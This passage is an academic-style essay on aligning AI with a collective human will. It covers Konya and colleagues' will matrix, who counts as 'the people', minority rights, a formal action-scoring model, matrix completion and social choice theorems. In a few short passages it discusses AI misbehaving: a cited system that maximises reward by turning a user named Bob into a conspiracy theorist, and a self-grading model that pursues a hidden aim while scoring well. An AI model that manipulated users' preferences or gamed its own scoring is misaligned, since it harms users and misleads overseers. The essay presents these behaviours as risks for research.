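Revel and Pénigaud admit that voting is imperfect and also depends on procedure. Their case for it rests largely on transparency, so it is stronger against language models that summarise what people have written than against a simple published formula applied to votes that anyone can recount. They propose an "AI Reflector", in which a language model prompts people to examine their opinions and then writes up where they agree and disagree. This might not need a will matrix, but it would be harder to explain. That is acceptable in a tool that only advises, but even advice can put pressure on officials. A minister who rejects "what the people want" may lose votes at the next election, however carefully the designers labelled the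 summary.

Konya and colleagues have a reasonable answer to much of this. They never claimed that the table contains a single verdict, and an indeterminate will can still exclude some futures. A doctor can tell that someone with pneumonia is ill, even though no single number measures health. Similarly, almost everyone would reject a future in which all humans die next year, and any sensible rule for combining their wishes would exclude it. But humanity's will often could not select one future from those that remain. A system would have to stay within that range and leave the choice to some further decision that people had reason to accept.

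The point about context is harder to answer because it concerns individual wills. Suppose a man would vote to admit refugees in a secret ballot but vote against admitting them in front of his neighbours. He would have thought about it in both cases, so the definition gives no reason to prefer one vote. Designers could specify that only informed, unhurried and secret answers count, but they would be making another choice on his behalf.

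People also disagree about whether a purely advisory tool can find anyone's will. A questionnaire that officials plan to ignore would fail Konya and colleagues' test, since the answers would not affect the future. But a consultation can have a known effect without being binding. For example, ministers could promise to respond publicly to its main proposals within a month and explain any rejections. Participants would then know what their votes could achieve, and parliament would still make the decision.

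### Who belongs to the people

All the estimates of public opinion in 1860 leave people out. Women could not vote for president, and neither could the nearly four million enslaved people whose freedom was at stake. Douglas, who would have won under Mackie's alternative rules, wanted the settlers of each western territory to decide whether to allow slavery there. He called this popular sovereignty, but he did not count enslaved people as part of the people.

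Political theorists call the question of who counts the boundary problem. A vote cannot settle who may vote, because somebody must first decide who may take part in it. Rousseau argues in *Voting* that the original agreement to form a state needs everyone's consent, and that those who refuse remain outside it as "foreigners among citizens". Once the state exists, living in its territory counts as consent. This assumes that people can live somewhere else, which they could not do if a single system governed the whole planet.

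A popular alternative is the all-affected principle, which gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects. The political philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that this is circular, because who is affected depends on the outcome, and the outcome depends on who votes. For example, a rich country that votes against sending aid after a flood abroad might claim that its decision left the victims unaffected, so they had no right to vote. He concluded that the principle should include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which would give practically everyone in the world a say in practically everything. Some theorists prefer to include only those whom a government can force to obey its decision. That would be easier to apply, but it would exclude the flood victims, along with most people who use a foreign company's AI by choice.

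Konya and colleagues prefer to align local systems with local wills, a position that resembles the all-affected principle. Including every living human in a global system avoids choosing between nations, but such a system would also affect children too young to answer, people not yet born, and animals.

**Children.** The will matrix gains a row whenever a baby is born, but a newborn has no considered preferences to put in it. Children old enough to weigh a choice do have a will on this definition, at least about the things they understand. Younger children's interests have to enter through other people's rows, as in the example entry where a parent wishes that her children never starve. This serves children whose parents wish them well, but it fails a girl whose parents want to marry her off at thirteen. In *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, Hobbes let guardians act for children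 and for adults who had lost the use of reason, but a guardian's acts count as the child's own only if the child, once able to reason, judges them reasonable. An AI system could use that test for decisions with lasting effects, though it would have to predict the child's later judgment.

The definition does worst with people who cannot act on their wishes. It counts only preferences strong enough to move someone to act, so anything that makes action harder can shrink the will it records. A prisoner may want a new government very much and have no way of showing it. If a regime punishes protest so harshly that nobody protests, the record may contain little opposition. The definition does cover what people would do in all situations, including after their release, but a system can sense only what people actually do. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that unequal access to devices and electricity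 limits what it can sense. They also imagine an ideal case in which acting takes no effort and every considered preference about the future counts. That would be a fairer standard for deciding whose wishes matter, though people in a coma or with advanced dementia would still need others to speak for them.

**Future generations.** People not yet born have no rows in the table, so they count only as far as living people care about them. It is hard to see how anyone could consult them, and which of them will exist depends partly on what we do now. But the argument began with the demand that humanity keep its agency "into the future", and most of the people who could exercise that agency later have not been born. If everyone alive agreed to build a system that no one could change, it would match the present will of humanity but take the choice away from everyone born later. People are added to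 the table as they are born, but this helps them only if systems can still respond to it. A defender of human agency therefore has a reason to limit what the living may make permanent, even when all of them agree.

**The dead.** Konya and colleagues leave open whether a row should disappear when a person dies, but for now they count only the living. Oddly, this means that a woman's considered wish to leave her land as a nature reserve has no weight of its own once she dies, although inheritance laws usually give such wishes some force. Giving the dead an equal vote would be much worse, since they vastly outnumber the living and cannot change their minds. Their wishes can still have some effect if living people choose to keep their promises to them.

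**Animals.** Hobbes argued in *Of the Interior Beginnings of Voluntary Motions* that appetites and fears alternate in other creatures too, so animals that deliberate "must necessarily also have" will. The restriction to humans comes from the word "humanity", not from the definition of will. In the will matrix, animals appear only in statements that people judge, such as "Humans no longer eat animals" or "Produce more Wagyu steak". Cattle have a great deal at stake in both, but what happens to them depends on how much people like beef and how much they mind killing. The all-affected principle seems to give them a claim. They cannot vote, but Hobbes thought an overseer could represent even a bridge, so a lack of reason need not prevent representation.

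**AI systems** have no rows either. Konya and colleagues do let them contribute columns, and one example is a moral statement about animals that ChatGPT wrote for people to judge. If some AI system turned out to weigh options and act on its preferences, Hobbes's account of will might apply to it as it does to a dog. That would still be a poor reason to give it an equal vote, because a company could run a million copies overnight and outvote a city. Whether such a system deserves protection from harm is a separate question, which depends on whether it has interests.

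The same separation helps with infants and animals, who can have a claim to protection without a claim to decide. But if the alignment target consists only of people's wills, those without votes are protected only when enough voters want them to be.

### When the majority is against you

Even people with a vote may need protection from the majority. Rousseau tried to show in *Voting* that losing a vote does not make a citizen less free. He argued that when an assembly votes on a law, each citizen gives an opinion on whether the law fits the general will. Those who lose, in his view, were mistaken about the general will, and would have acted against their own deeper will if they had won. He allowed that this holds only while the majority expresses the general will.

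Konya and colleagues cannot use this argument. On their definition, a woman who loses a vote is not mistaken about humanity's will, because her own will remains part of it. The decision against her therefore needs a justification other than the claim that humanity wants it.

They use the statements "Alice marries Bob" and "Bob marries Carol" as examples of wishes that conflict. In the full table, everyone on Earth has an entry under "Alice marries Bob". Suppose Alice and Bob have different religions and three million people object to the match. A simple count would let strangers forbid the marriage. Counting only the people the marriage affects would help, but the objectors could say it affects them because it offends them. The couple need a rule that makes some decisions theirs alone, and the definition of humanity's will does not include one.

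Requiring a supermajority limits what a bare majority can do. Rousseau thought graver questions should require a vote closer to unanimity, while urgent ones should need a majority of only one. But a high threshold makes a cruel law harder to repeal as well as harder to pass. If repeal takes three-quarters of the votes, just over a quarter of voters can block it. Governments can also abuse the exception for urgency by declaring emergencies.

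Another safeguard is the chance to appeal and reopen decisions, which Revel and Pénigaud consider essential to democracy. This is valuable when a decision can be reversed, but it cannot help someone the state has already executed.

Rights go further by taking some options away from the majority. People can agree on these rights themselves and change them by a slow procedure, so rights are usually compatible with self-government. The two conflict when a lasting majority wants to persecute someone. Anyone who thinks the persecution would still be wrong must accept that something other than the collective will has authority over powerful systems.

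Masley's *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?* shows how easily talk of democratic AI can hide this problem. He describes a "homogenizing" democracy, which tries to discover the good values that most people supposedly hold, organise society around them and push minorities into going along. He contrasts it with a society in which shared rules stop Christians from forcing other people to go to church. An AI system could serve either, but a tool that finds values most people share would suit the homogenizing kind very well unless a separate rule limited how anyone could use the findings.

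### Whether more participation is the answer

In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2022) opposes involving more people in more decisions about how developers design and deploy AI. He argues that these decisions do not need that kind of public justification, that existing institutions already do much of what participation is meant to do, and that participation uses so many resources that it causes injustices of its own. He also thinks it is morally short-sighted, because the public overlooks problems too, and the wrong remedy for the injustices that worry its supporters. He would prefer to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

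The objection about resources is especially strong against a project that aims to record everyone's will. Konya and colleagues themselves calculate that if each person on Earth contributed one statement and could judge any statement in ten seconds, filling the whole table would take more than thirty lifetimes. If everybody did nothing else for a year, they would fill 0.04 percent of it. People with spare time and good internet connections would also find it easiest to take part.

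In practice, a system would ask only a small part of these questions and estimate the rest. For a legislature, Konya and colleagues suggest concentrating on stable, widely shared wishes about matters that government policy can address. Narrowing the questions makes the task manageable but gives considerable power to whoever chooses them. It also does little about short-sightedness, because a thousand well-informed adults may still forget about people in other countries, or people not yet born, if nobody has the job of raising their interests.

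Himmelreich's claim that existing institutions already provide the needed oversight is less convincing for AI that crosses borders. A national regulator answers to its own citizens, while a company may offer the same model in a hundred countries, some of which have no effective regulator. His alternative is also compatible with much of the original argument, since agencies more accountable to the public would bring powerful institutions closer to the public's will without consulting everyone on every decision.

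Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) answer sceptics more generally in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*. They identify eight common arguments against democratising AI that seem plausible but rest on misconceptions. They accept that it may have real drawbacks and point out that people still disagree about what it means. How far Himmelreich's objections apply depends on which meaning is used. A public vote on every dataset used to train a medical AI would be slow and expensive, and few voters would know enough to judge. A parliament could instead decide what tests the AI must pass before hospitals use it, which would also be a form of democratic control and take very little of the public's time.

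## A mathematical model of a system that follows a collective will

Konya and colleagues describe their proposal in equations as well as words. The equations separate the tasks that any system following people's will has to do, which makes it easier to find where such a system could fail.

### Kinds of wishes

Each entry $w_t^{ij}$ of the will matrix measures how well statement *j* fits the will of person *i* at time *t*, for example on a scale from −1 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support).

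Some parts of the matrix are convergent, so nearly everyone's entries agree, as they would for "humans don't all die next year". Other parts are divergent, such as which country should have the largest economy in ten years, where Nigerians and Chinese people would probably disagree about which of their two countries it should be. A parliament looking for a law that most people can accept mainly needs the convergent parts. An AI system that takes millions of actions also needs the divergent parts, because knowing what everyone likes is not enough to know where people start to object.

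Wishes can also rest on mistakes. The misinformed part of the matrix is whatever would change if everyone understood the world perfectly. Wishes about means are especially prone to mistakes because they depend on beliefs about cause and effect. For example, someone may want to abolish nuclear reactors only because she thinks they cause cancer, when her end is to prevent slow, painful deaths. Konya and colleagues would give priority to informed wishes and to ends. But the matrix holds "no reactors" and "no slow, painful deaths" in separate, unconnected columns, so a system could not use new evidence about reactors to correct her entry. Konya and colleagues suggest that a network linking means to ends may eventually have to replace the matrix.

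A system can observe some entries in the matrix through votes and extrapolate others. If someone agrees that dogs are our best friends and that nobody should harm people's friends, they probably object to harming dogs. In a large matrix, nearly all the entries would have to be guesses like this.

### How the system chooses

An alignment system has five functions: it senses people's will, identifies the actions open to it, predicts their effects, assesses how well those effects fit the will, and executes the best action. An energy ministry, for instance, might survey residents, list the power plants it could build, forecast each plant's effect on bills and pollution, compare the forecasts with the survey and sign a contract. Konya and colleagues combine these functions in one equation, which is easier to read in two parts:

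$$F(a, \tau) = \sum_{k} P(x_\tau^k \mid x_t, a)\, \phi(x_\tau^k, w_t)$$

$$a^* = \underset{a \in \Gamma(x_t)}{\operatorname{argmax}} \sum_{\tau=t+1}^{\infty} F(a, \tau)$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $t$ and $\tau$ | The present, and some later time |
| $x_t$ | The state of the universe now |
| $x_\tau^k$ | One of the states the universe could be in at the later time (*k* numbers the states) |
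| $a$ | An action the system could take now |
| $\Gamma(x_t)$ | All the actions that are possible now |
| $P(x_\tau^k \mid x_t, a)$ | The probability of that later state, given the present state and the action |
| $w_t$ | The will of humanity as the system senses it now, for example as a will matrix |
| $\phi(x_\tau^k, w_t)$ | How well the later state fits that will |
| $F(a, \tau)$ | The fit to expect at the later time if the system takes the action |
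| argmax | "The action that makes the following total largest" |
| $a^*$ | The action the system executes |

For a given action and later moment, the equation multiplies the probability of each state at that moment by how well the state fits people's will, then adds the results. This sum is *F*, the expected fit at that moment. Adding *F* over all later moments gives the action's total, and the system executes the action with the highest total.

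No real system could do this exactly, and Konya and colleagues expect only approximations. The equation also describes an organisation that serves another goal, such as profit, if that goal replaces $w_t$. The set $\Gamma$ includes every possible action, even ones that would violate someone's rights, so a designer who wanted to protect people from the majority would have to remove those actions before scoring.

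### A version for language models

Konya and colleagues also give a version that existing language models could run. An action is now a piece of text: a model receives a prompt *x* and could give any of several answers *y*. Four steps produce a score for each answer:

A language model, $G_c$, predicts the effects of an answer as $y_c = G_c(p_c(x, y))$, where $p_c(x, y)$ is the question of what effects a model would have on the future if it gave answer *y* to prompt *x*. The output, $y_c$, describes those effects in words.

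For each statement in the will matrix, a model called $G_a$ then gives the described effects a score, $y_a^j = G_a(p_a(y_c, s^j))$. The text of statement *j* is $s^j$, and $p_a$ is a second question, about how well the effects fit that statement. The score $y_a^j$ ranges from −1 if the effects go against the statement to 1 if they fulfil it, and is 0 if they are unrelated to it. The list of all the scores is $y_a$.

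The aggregation rule $\psi$ combines everyone's entries for each statement $j$ into a single number, $W_t^j$. The list of these numbers is $W_t = \psi(w_t)$.

The function $\gamma$ combines the two lists, $W_t$ and $y_a$, into one overall score, $\phi_t = \gamma(W_t, y_a)$. One way to do this is to multiply $W_t^j$ by $y_a^j$ for each statement $j$ and add up the products.

The system then gives the answer with the highest score:

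$$y_t^* = \underset{y_t \in \Gamma(x_t)}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \gamma\big(\psi(w_t),\ g_a(g_c(x_t, y_t), s)\big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the prompt at time *t*, $\Gamma(x_t)$ is the set of possible answers, $y_t$ is one of them, $y_t^*$ is the one the system gives, and *s* is all the statements together. $g_c$ and $g_a$ are shorthand for putting the two questions to the two models.

A developer could run this calculation each time the system answers, or use the scores as rewards in training. Its advantage over ordinary RLHF, in which people judge the answers themselves, is that once people have judged an outcome such as cleaner air, the system can apply their judgment to any action whose effect on the air it can predict. But with 100,000 statements and ten possible answers, $G_a$ would have to produce a million scores for a single prompt, so Konya and colleagues suggest training a model that needs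 less computing to imitate the scores.

This version also drops the probabilities. The original equation covers every possible future at every later time, but $y_c$ is a single description of what will probably happen. If an action has a 99 percent chance of doing a little good and a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, $y_c$ may leave out the disaster.

### A coal plant or a solar plant

Suppose a town has three residents, P1, P2 and P3, and a will matrix with two statements, one in favour of clean air and one in favour of cheap power. The town can build a coal plant or a solar plant.

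| | Clean air | Cheap power |
|---|---|---|
| P1's will | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| P2's will | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| P3's will | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| Average will | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Effect of coal plant | −0.8 | 0.9 |
| Effect of solar plant | 0.6 | 0.3 |

If the aggregation rule is averaging, the coal plant scores 0.5 × (−0.8) + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.14. The solar plant scores 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.48, so the system builds the solar plant.

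The same calculation for each resident separately gives these scores:

| | Coal plant | Solar plant |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| P2 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| P3 | −0.98 | 0.54 |

P1 and P2 prefer coal, so the coal plant wins a majority vote two to one. Unlike a majority vote, averaging takes into account how much worse coal would be for P3. Both rules use the same matrix and predictions, so the matrix alone does not determine the decision. Mathematicians have proved that no rule for combining preferences can have every property people might want.

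Averaging assumes that a 1.0 from P1 means as much as a 1.0 from P3, which is hard to check. It also rewards lying. P1 could get the coal plant by pretending to dislike clean air and reporting −0.6 instead of 0.2. But unlike a large majority vote, where one person's ballot almost never changes the result, averaging lets every vote move the score. This matters to Konya and colleagues because, on their definition, a system senses people's will only through actions that affect the future. They prove, for a simple case with two actions and two statements, that voting for a statement makes the matching action more likely.

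The choice of statements can also change the decision. Suppose someone adds a third column, "low electricity bills", with the same entries and effects as "cheap power". Averaging now gives the coal plant 0.68 and the solar plant 0.66, although nobody's wishes have changed. Whoever writes the statements could therefore decide the outcome by repeating one in different words. Konya and colleagues leave open how to combine scores across statements, and note that economists' work on combining preferences across people does not directly cover it.

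### Filling in the missing entries

If each of the world's eight billion people contributed one statement for everyone to vote on, humanity could fill in only 0.04 percent of the table of votes in a year. At ten seconds a vote, a person voting without pause would cast about 3.2 million of the eight billion votes needed from them in that time.

As more people take part, they cast a smaller share of the possible votes, because the number of possible votes grows with the square of the number of participants. If each person contributes one statement and casts 15 votes, 1,000 people fill 1.5 percent of the vote matrix, and a million people fill only 0.0015 percent. Uneven voting adds to the problem. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) notes that when participants can vote as often as they like, some groups cast far more votes than others and bias the totals.

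Konya and colleagues hope to fill in the missing votes with elicitation inference, which predicts them from the votes people did cast. This works only if people's wishes follow patterns. Suppose everyone's views on energy depend only on how much they mind pollution and how much they mind paying. Two numbers then describe each person, and two more describe how strongly each statement involves those traits. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products gives the matrix entry for any person and statement. Such a matrix has a rank of two. With a million people and a million statements, about four million numbers determine all trillion entries.

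*Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization* (Candès and Recht, 2008) proved that a computer can perfectly recover most low-rank matrices from a random sample of their entries. *The Power of Convex Relaxation* (Candès and Tao, 2009) showed that this takes on the order of *nr* log *n* entries for an *n* × *n* matrix of rank *r*. If humanity's matrix had a rank of ten, each person would need to cast about 230 votes, leaving aside constant factors that could be large. At ten seconds a vote, this would take under forty minutes. But nobody knows the rank of humanity's wishes, and without an assumption such as low rank, there is no way to guess the missing entries.

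*Faster Peace via Inclusivity* (Bilich, Masood and colleagues, 2023) describes an early method from Remesh. The method searches for a matrix that makes the votes people cast likely, while penalising complicated patterns by limiting a quantity closely related to rank. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method, STUMP, which also uses the wording of the statements. A language model turns each statement into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. STUMP learns another list for each participant, along with a way to convert between the two kinds of list, and combines them to estimate the chance that the participant agrees with the statement.

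Konya, Qiu and colleagues (2022), who introduced STUMP in *Elicitation Inference Optimization for Multi-Principal-Agent Alignment*, found that the number of votes needed per person stayed constant as they added people and statements. This is better than Candès and Tao's formula, in which the number slowly rises. The results are compatible because STUMP only approximates the matrix and gets extra information from the statements' wording. However, if the added people disagree in new ways, the rank will rise and everyone will have to cast more votes.

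Unusual wishes are the hardest to infer. In the extreme case, which Candès and Tao describe, a pattern appears in only one entry, and no method can recover it without sampling that entry. Suppose a man votes like his neighbours on everything except a proposal to build the solar plant over the village cemetery. Unless someone asks him about the cemetery, the system will probably record his neighbours' view as his. Inference can also hide disagreement between groups. In an example from Lequeu and colleagues, one group supports a first proposal and opposes a second, and another group does the reverse. A model that predicts 50 percent support for each proposal in each group is equally inaccurate for both groups, so it would pass a common test of fairness even though its predictions show no disagreement between them.

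Bilich and colleagues estimate the error in an inferred result by checking how much the result varies among matrices that fit the votes about equally well. With 15 votes each from about 100 online workers, they put the typical error in a statement's total support at 1.5 percentage points. But this estimate assumes that the pattern is simple, and *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* still lists the margin of error for totals with inferred votes as an unsolved problem. Konya and colleagues propose hiding some real votes from the model to test whether it predicts them, and showing people the votes it has predicted on their behalf. Seeing these predictions could help the man in the village, but only if he looked through enough of them to find the one about the cemetery.

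### Today's wishes and tomorrow's

The central equation evaluates every later state of the universe by $w_t$, the will of people alive now. If the town builds a coal plant today and its residents vote to close it in 2060, the equation counts the closure as a loss wherever it conflicts with what residents want now. The system would therefore have a reason to prefer a plant that nobody could close. It would sense people's will again before its next decision, but by then it might be too late to undo the previous one.

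In an appendix, Konya and colleagues give a more flexible equation that can include past wills and predictions of future ones, each with its own discount. A third discount, β, makes effects count for less the later they occur. They write that setting all three discounts to zero gives the simpler equation, but this must be a slip. A β of zero would remove all later effects, so β has to be 1.

Including future wills creates a different danger, because the system can influence what people will want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob does not want to see them and rates the first one at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each later one at 100. If the system scores each step by what Bob wants at that step, its best policy over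 three or more steps is to convert him. Scoring every step by his original wishes would protect him. But if he had been a conspiracy theorist from the start, the system would keep showing him conspiracy theories, even though he would not want them if he ever stopped being one.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing wishes should count. Each either encouraged influence that people might not want or was so cautious that in many situations the system could not act. The researchers still think acceptable compromises are possible, since people manage to help friends whose wishes change. A government or an AI company would have to choose such a compromise for millions of people at once, and it might gain from changing their wishes.

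The infinite sum can also fail to rank two actions. Suppose the solar plant scores 0.48 every year forever and the coal plant 0.14. Both totals are infinite, so the equation cannot rank the plants, even though solar is better every year. A β below 1 solves this by making the totals finite, but with a β of 0.99, an effect 500 years away has less than 1 percent of the weight of an effect today. Another solution is to add up the yearly differences between the two plants, which favours solar without discounting the future. That may not work when one action is better in some years and worse in others, because the running total may keep switching between positive and negative.

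### Errors in prediction

A system with a perfect record of people's wishes can still choose badly because of one wrong forecast. If it missed most of the coal plant's pollution and predicted an effect on clean air of −0.1 instead of −0.8, averaging would give coal 0.49 and solar 0.48, and the town would get the coal plant.

Such errors become more dangerous as the number of possible actions grows. A system that picks the highest of a million scores will tend to pick an action whose score is overestimated. Konya and colleagues accept that the scores are reliable only for actions whose effects the system can predict accurately. An AI that does things nobody has tried before would often take actions whose effects it can't predict accurately.

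### Improving AI and its alignment system together

Konya and colleagues hope that more capable AI will improve these predictions, and they distinguish a weak version of this hope from a strong one. In the weak version, developers use new AI to improve the tools that guide AI. Remesh did this when it began using GPT-4 to write summaries and questions within months of the model's release. Such improvements are not guaranteed to keep up with advances in AI.

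In the strong version, the language model that the system is meant to guide would also do much of the guiding, by predicting the effects of its own answers, extrapolating people's wishes and scoring the effects against those wishes. Getting better at reasoning about causes would make it better at all three tasks, and training on them might make it more capable in general. Its alignment would then improve along with its power. Konya and colleagues call this a "rational conjecture" and say that experiments must test it before anyone relies on it.

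There is reason to doubt the strong version. A model that can predict what people want does not necessarily try to bring it about. If training gave it some other aim, better predictions could help it find answers that score well and serve that aim. A model that grades its own answers may also miss the same danger when it answers and when it grades. The equations allow developers to use a separate model for grading, which would make shared mistakes less likely. But this would remove the attraction of the strong version, because improving one model would no longer automatically improve the other.

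Greater intelligence would also not settle which aggregation rule to use. Even with perfect predictions, averaging would still lead to the solar plant and a majority vote to the coal plant.

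## What theorems say about combining preferences

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of aggregation rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces it to the eighteenth-century Frenchmen Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda. The field's most famous results show which reasonable properties a rule cannot have all at once.

### Arrow's theorem

Suppose a town can build a bridge, a clinic or a school, and its voters fall into three equal groups:

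| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Bridge | Clinic | School |
| Group 2 | Clinic | School | Bridge |
| Group 3 | School | Bridge | Clinic |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer the bridge to the clinic, groups 1 and 2 prefer the clinic to the school, and groups 2 and 3 prefer the school to the bridge. Every voter has a consistent ranking, but the majority preferences form a cycle, like the one Riker claimed to find in the 1860 election. Whatever the town builds, two-thirds of its voters would have preferred another option.

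The economist Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 whether any other rule could avoid this. He considered rules that take everyone's ranking and produce one collective ranking, and he imposed these conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* explains:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule works for any consistent rankings people may have.
- **Social ordering:** the result is always a ranking, never a cycle.
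- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no one person whose preferences always prevail.

Arrow proved that when there are at least three options, no rule meets all of them.

The cycle in the table helps explain why. A group is decisive if the collective ranking puts one option above another whenever all its members do, whatever anyone else thinks. The Pareto condition makes the whole population decisive. Suppose groups 1 and 2, of any size, are decisive together. Both prefer the clinic to the school, so the collective ranking does too. If it also puts the bridge above the school, then group 1 has prevailed on that pair against everyone else. If it doesn't, the clinic must rank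 above the bridge, and group 2 has prevailed on that pair against everyone else.

If a group gets its way on one pair of options when everyone else disagrees, independence means it will do so whenever people's rankings of that pair are the same, whatever they think of other options. A further step, which uses the Pareto condition, shows that the group is decisive, meaning it gets its way on every pair. Any decisive group of two or more people therefore contains a smaller decisive group. Repeating the argument eventually leaves one person, who is a dictator.

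Arrow's theorem shows that no method can turn every set of individual rankings into a consistent ranking of possible futures while meeting his other conditions. It doesn't show that people want nothing in common. A rule can still reject a future that everyone ranks below another, and majority voting works well between two options. Majority cycles may also be rare in practice, as Mackie argued. The theorem applies only to rules based on rankings, but the will matrix also records how much people want things.

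### Strategic votes, private choices and inconsistent judgments

A rule has to use the rankings people report, which may not be their real ones. In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that if a rule always picks a single winner without using chance, and at least three options can win, then either one voter is a dictator or somebody can sometimes get a better result by voting dishonestly. For example, suppose 40 people want the bridge most, 35 the clinic and 25 the school. The bridge wins a count of first choices. But if the school's supporters prefer the clinic to the bridge, they can make the clinic win by reporting it as their first choice.

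This complicates Konya and colleagues' definition, which requires votes to affect the future, because that effect also gives voters a possible reason to lie. The theorem doesn't show that people will lie. To benefit from lying, they would need some idea of how others were voting, and a single vote among billions rarely changes anything. The main danger is parties, companies and governments that can coordinate many votes.

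Amartya Sen, another economist, proved in 1970 that even a small amount of personal freedom can conflict with the Pareto condition. In his example, two men have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The first, a prude, would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the second man enjoy it. The second man would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than leave it unread. If each man may decide whether to read the book himself or leave it unread, then "nobody reads it" ranks above "the prude reads it", and "the second man reads it" ranks above "nobody reads it". But both men prefer the prude to read it rather than the second man, so the Pareto condition ranks "the prude reads it" above "the second man reads it", which completes a cycle.

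Rights are still coherent under Sen's result, but a system that always protects private choices must sometimes refuse something that everyone prefers. This conflict comes from wishes about other people's lives, such as the strangers' objections to Alice marrying Bob. A designer could ignore such wishes, but that would exclude part of people's wills.

Groups also have to combine beliefs and principles. Grossi and Pigozzi (2014), in *Judgment Aggregation*, introduce the theory of how, and whether, a group can combine opinions on logically connected issues into one position. Suppose a panel of three has to advise a company about an AI model:

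| | The model is dangerous | Companies should withhold dangerous models | The company should withhold this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent, but the majority accepts two premises and rejects what follows from them. In 2002 the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that changing the voting threshold would not solve the general problem. They showed that no procedure can always give complete and consistent answers if it accepts any consistent opinions, treats all people alike, and decides every statement in the same way from people's opinions on that statement alone.

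So a group that votes separately on each principle for an AI system can't count on the resulting list being consistent. It can still reach a consistent position in other ways. The panel could vote on the two premises and draw the conclusion, which would lead it to advise withholding the model, or vote only on the conclusion, which would lead it to advise release. Someone has to choose between these procedures. Separate votes cause no inconsistency if the statements have no logical connection.

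### Ways out and their costs

*Social choice* (Sen, 2008) surveys responses to Arrow's theorem. One is to limit the preferences a rule must handle, and another is to require less consistency in the result. A further response is to use more information than rankings contain.

**Strength of preference.** If a person's preferences about gambles are consistent, they can be used to assign a numerical value to each outcome. Suppose a woman likes the bridge best and the school least, and is indifferent between getting the clinic for certain and a gamble with a 70 percent chance of the bridge and a 30 percent chance of the school. The clinic is then worth 0.7 to her on a scale where the school is worth 0 and the bridge 1. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that the collective value of an outcome must be a weighted sum of its values to individuals if collective preferences about gambles follow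 the same consistency axioms as individual ones, and if society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, use his theorem to justify judging AI systems by such sums.

The theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be. Gambles show how much the woman likes the clinic compared with her own best and worst options, but not whether she cares more about the whole matter than her neighbour does, so somebody has to make that comparison. The economist Peter Diamond challenged the assumption about collective preferences. He objected that society might reasonably prefer to toss a coin when two people have an equal claim to something only one can have. A weighted sum leaves out the fairness of the toss.

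**Restricted preferences.** In 1948 the economist Duncan Black showed that majority cycles cannot occur when preferences are single-peaked. This means that the options can be placed on a line so that everyone has a favourite position and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. Views about how much to spend on a library might fit this pattern. With an odd number of voters, the middle voter's favourite then beats every other option. The town's three options cannot be placed on such a line, because the middle option would be nobody's last choice, and each of the town's options is some group's last choice.

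But many questions involve more than one dimension. Power plants, for example, differ in cost, pollution and reliability. When two or more dimensions matter, cycles can easily return. A designer who requires single-peaked preferences also has to ignore the people who don't have them.

**Deliberation.** John Dryzek and Christian List argued in 2003 that discussion could produce such a pattern. People who still disagree about the best option may come to agree on the question that divides them, such as how much to pay for cleaner air. Discussion can also reveal new options, and it makes lying riskier because others can ask for reasons.

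List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean tested the idea in 2013 with data from deliberative polls, which question a sample of the public before and after informed discussion. Preferences came closer to being single-peaked after discussion, even though agreement on the best policy did not generally increase. The change was larger on less prominent issues and among participants who appeared to have deliberated more effectively. The effect may therefore be weakest on the issues that already divide people most.

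In computer simulations that Soroush Rafiee Rad and Olivier Roy published in 2021, discussion tended to create cycles when participants were strongly biased toward their own opinions. Organisers can influence the result by suggesting which dimension matters. A debate about the cost of the power plants and one about their safety could each produce a stable majority, but for different plants.

**Lotteries.** A town with a majority cycle could draw lots. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes maximal lotteries, which give each option a probability such that no other lottery would beat them on average in a majority comparison. In the town's case, each option gets a one-third chance. If one option beats every other, it always wins, even if only by a bare majority.

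Another possibility is to draw a voter at random and follow that person's first choice. Nobody gains by lying, because a ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then it alone decides the outcome. The method also gives every minority a chance of deciding in proportion to its size, including a malicious one like the 1 percent in Yudkowsky's example. That might be tolerable for choosing a film, but few people would let a random draw settle an irreversible decision for the whole planet.

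### The voting rule inside AI training

AI companies already have to combine preferences, because the people who compare a chatbot's answers often disagree. Training uses loss functions, which measure how badly a model fits its data. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes these functions as implicit rules for combining preferences. Halpern and colleagues show that the standard loss function in RLHF ranks answers by Borda count, a voting method.

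The Borda score of an answer *y* is the average share of people who prefer it to another answer *z* drawn at random:

$$B(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[P(y \succ z)\big]$$

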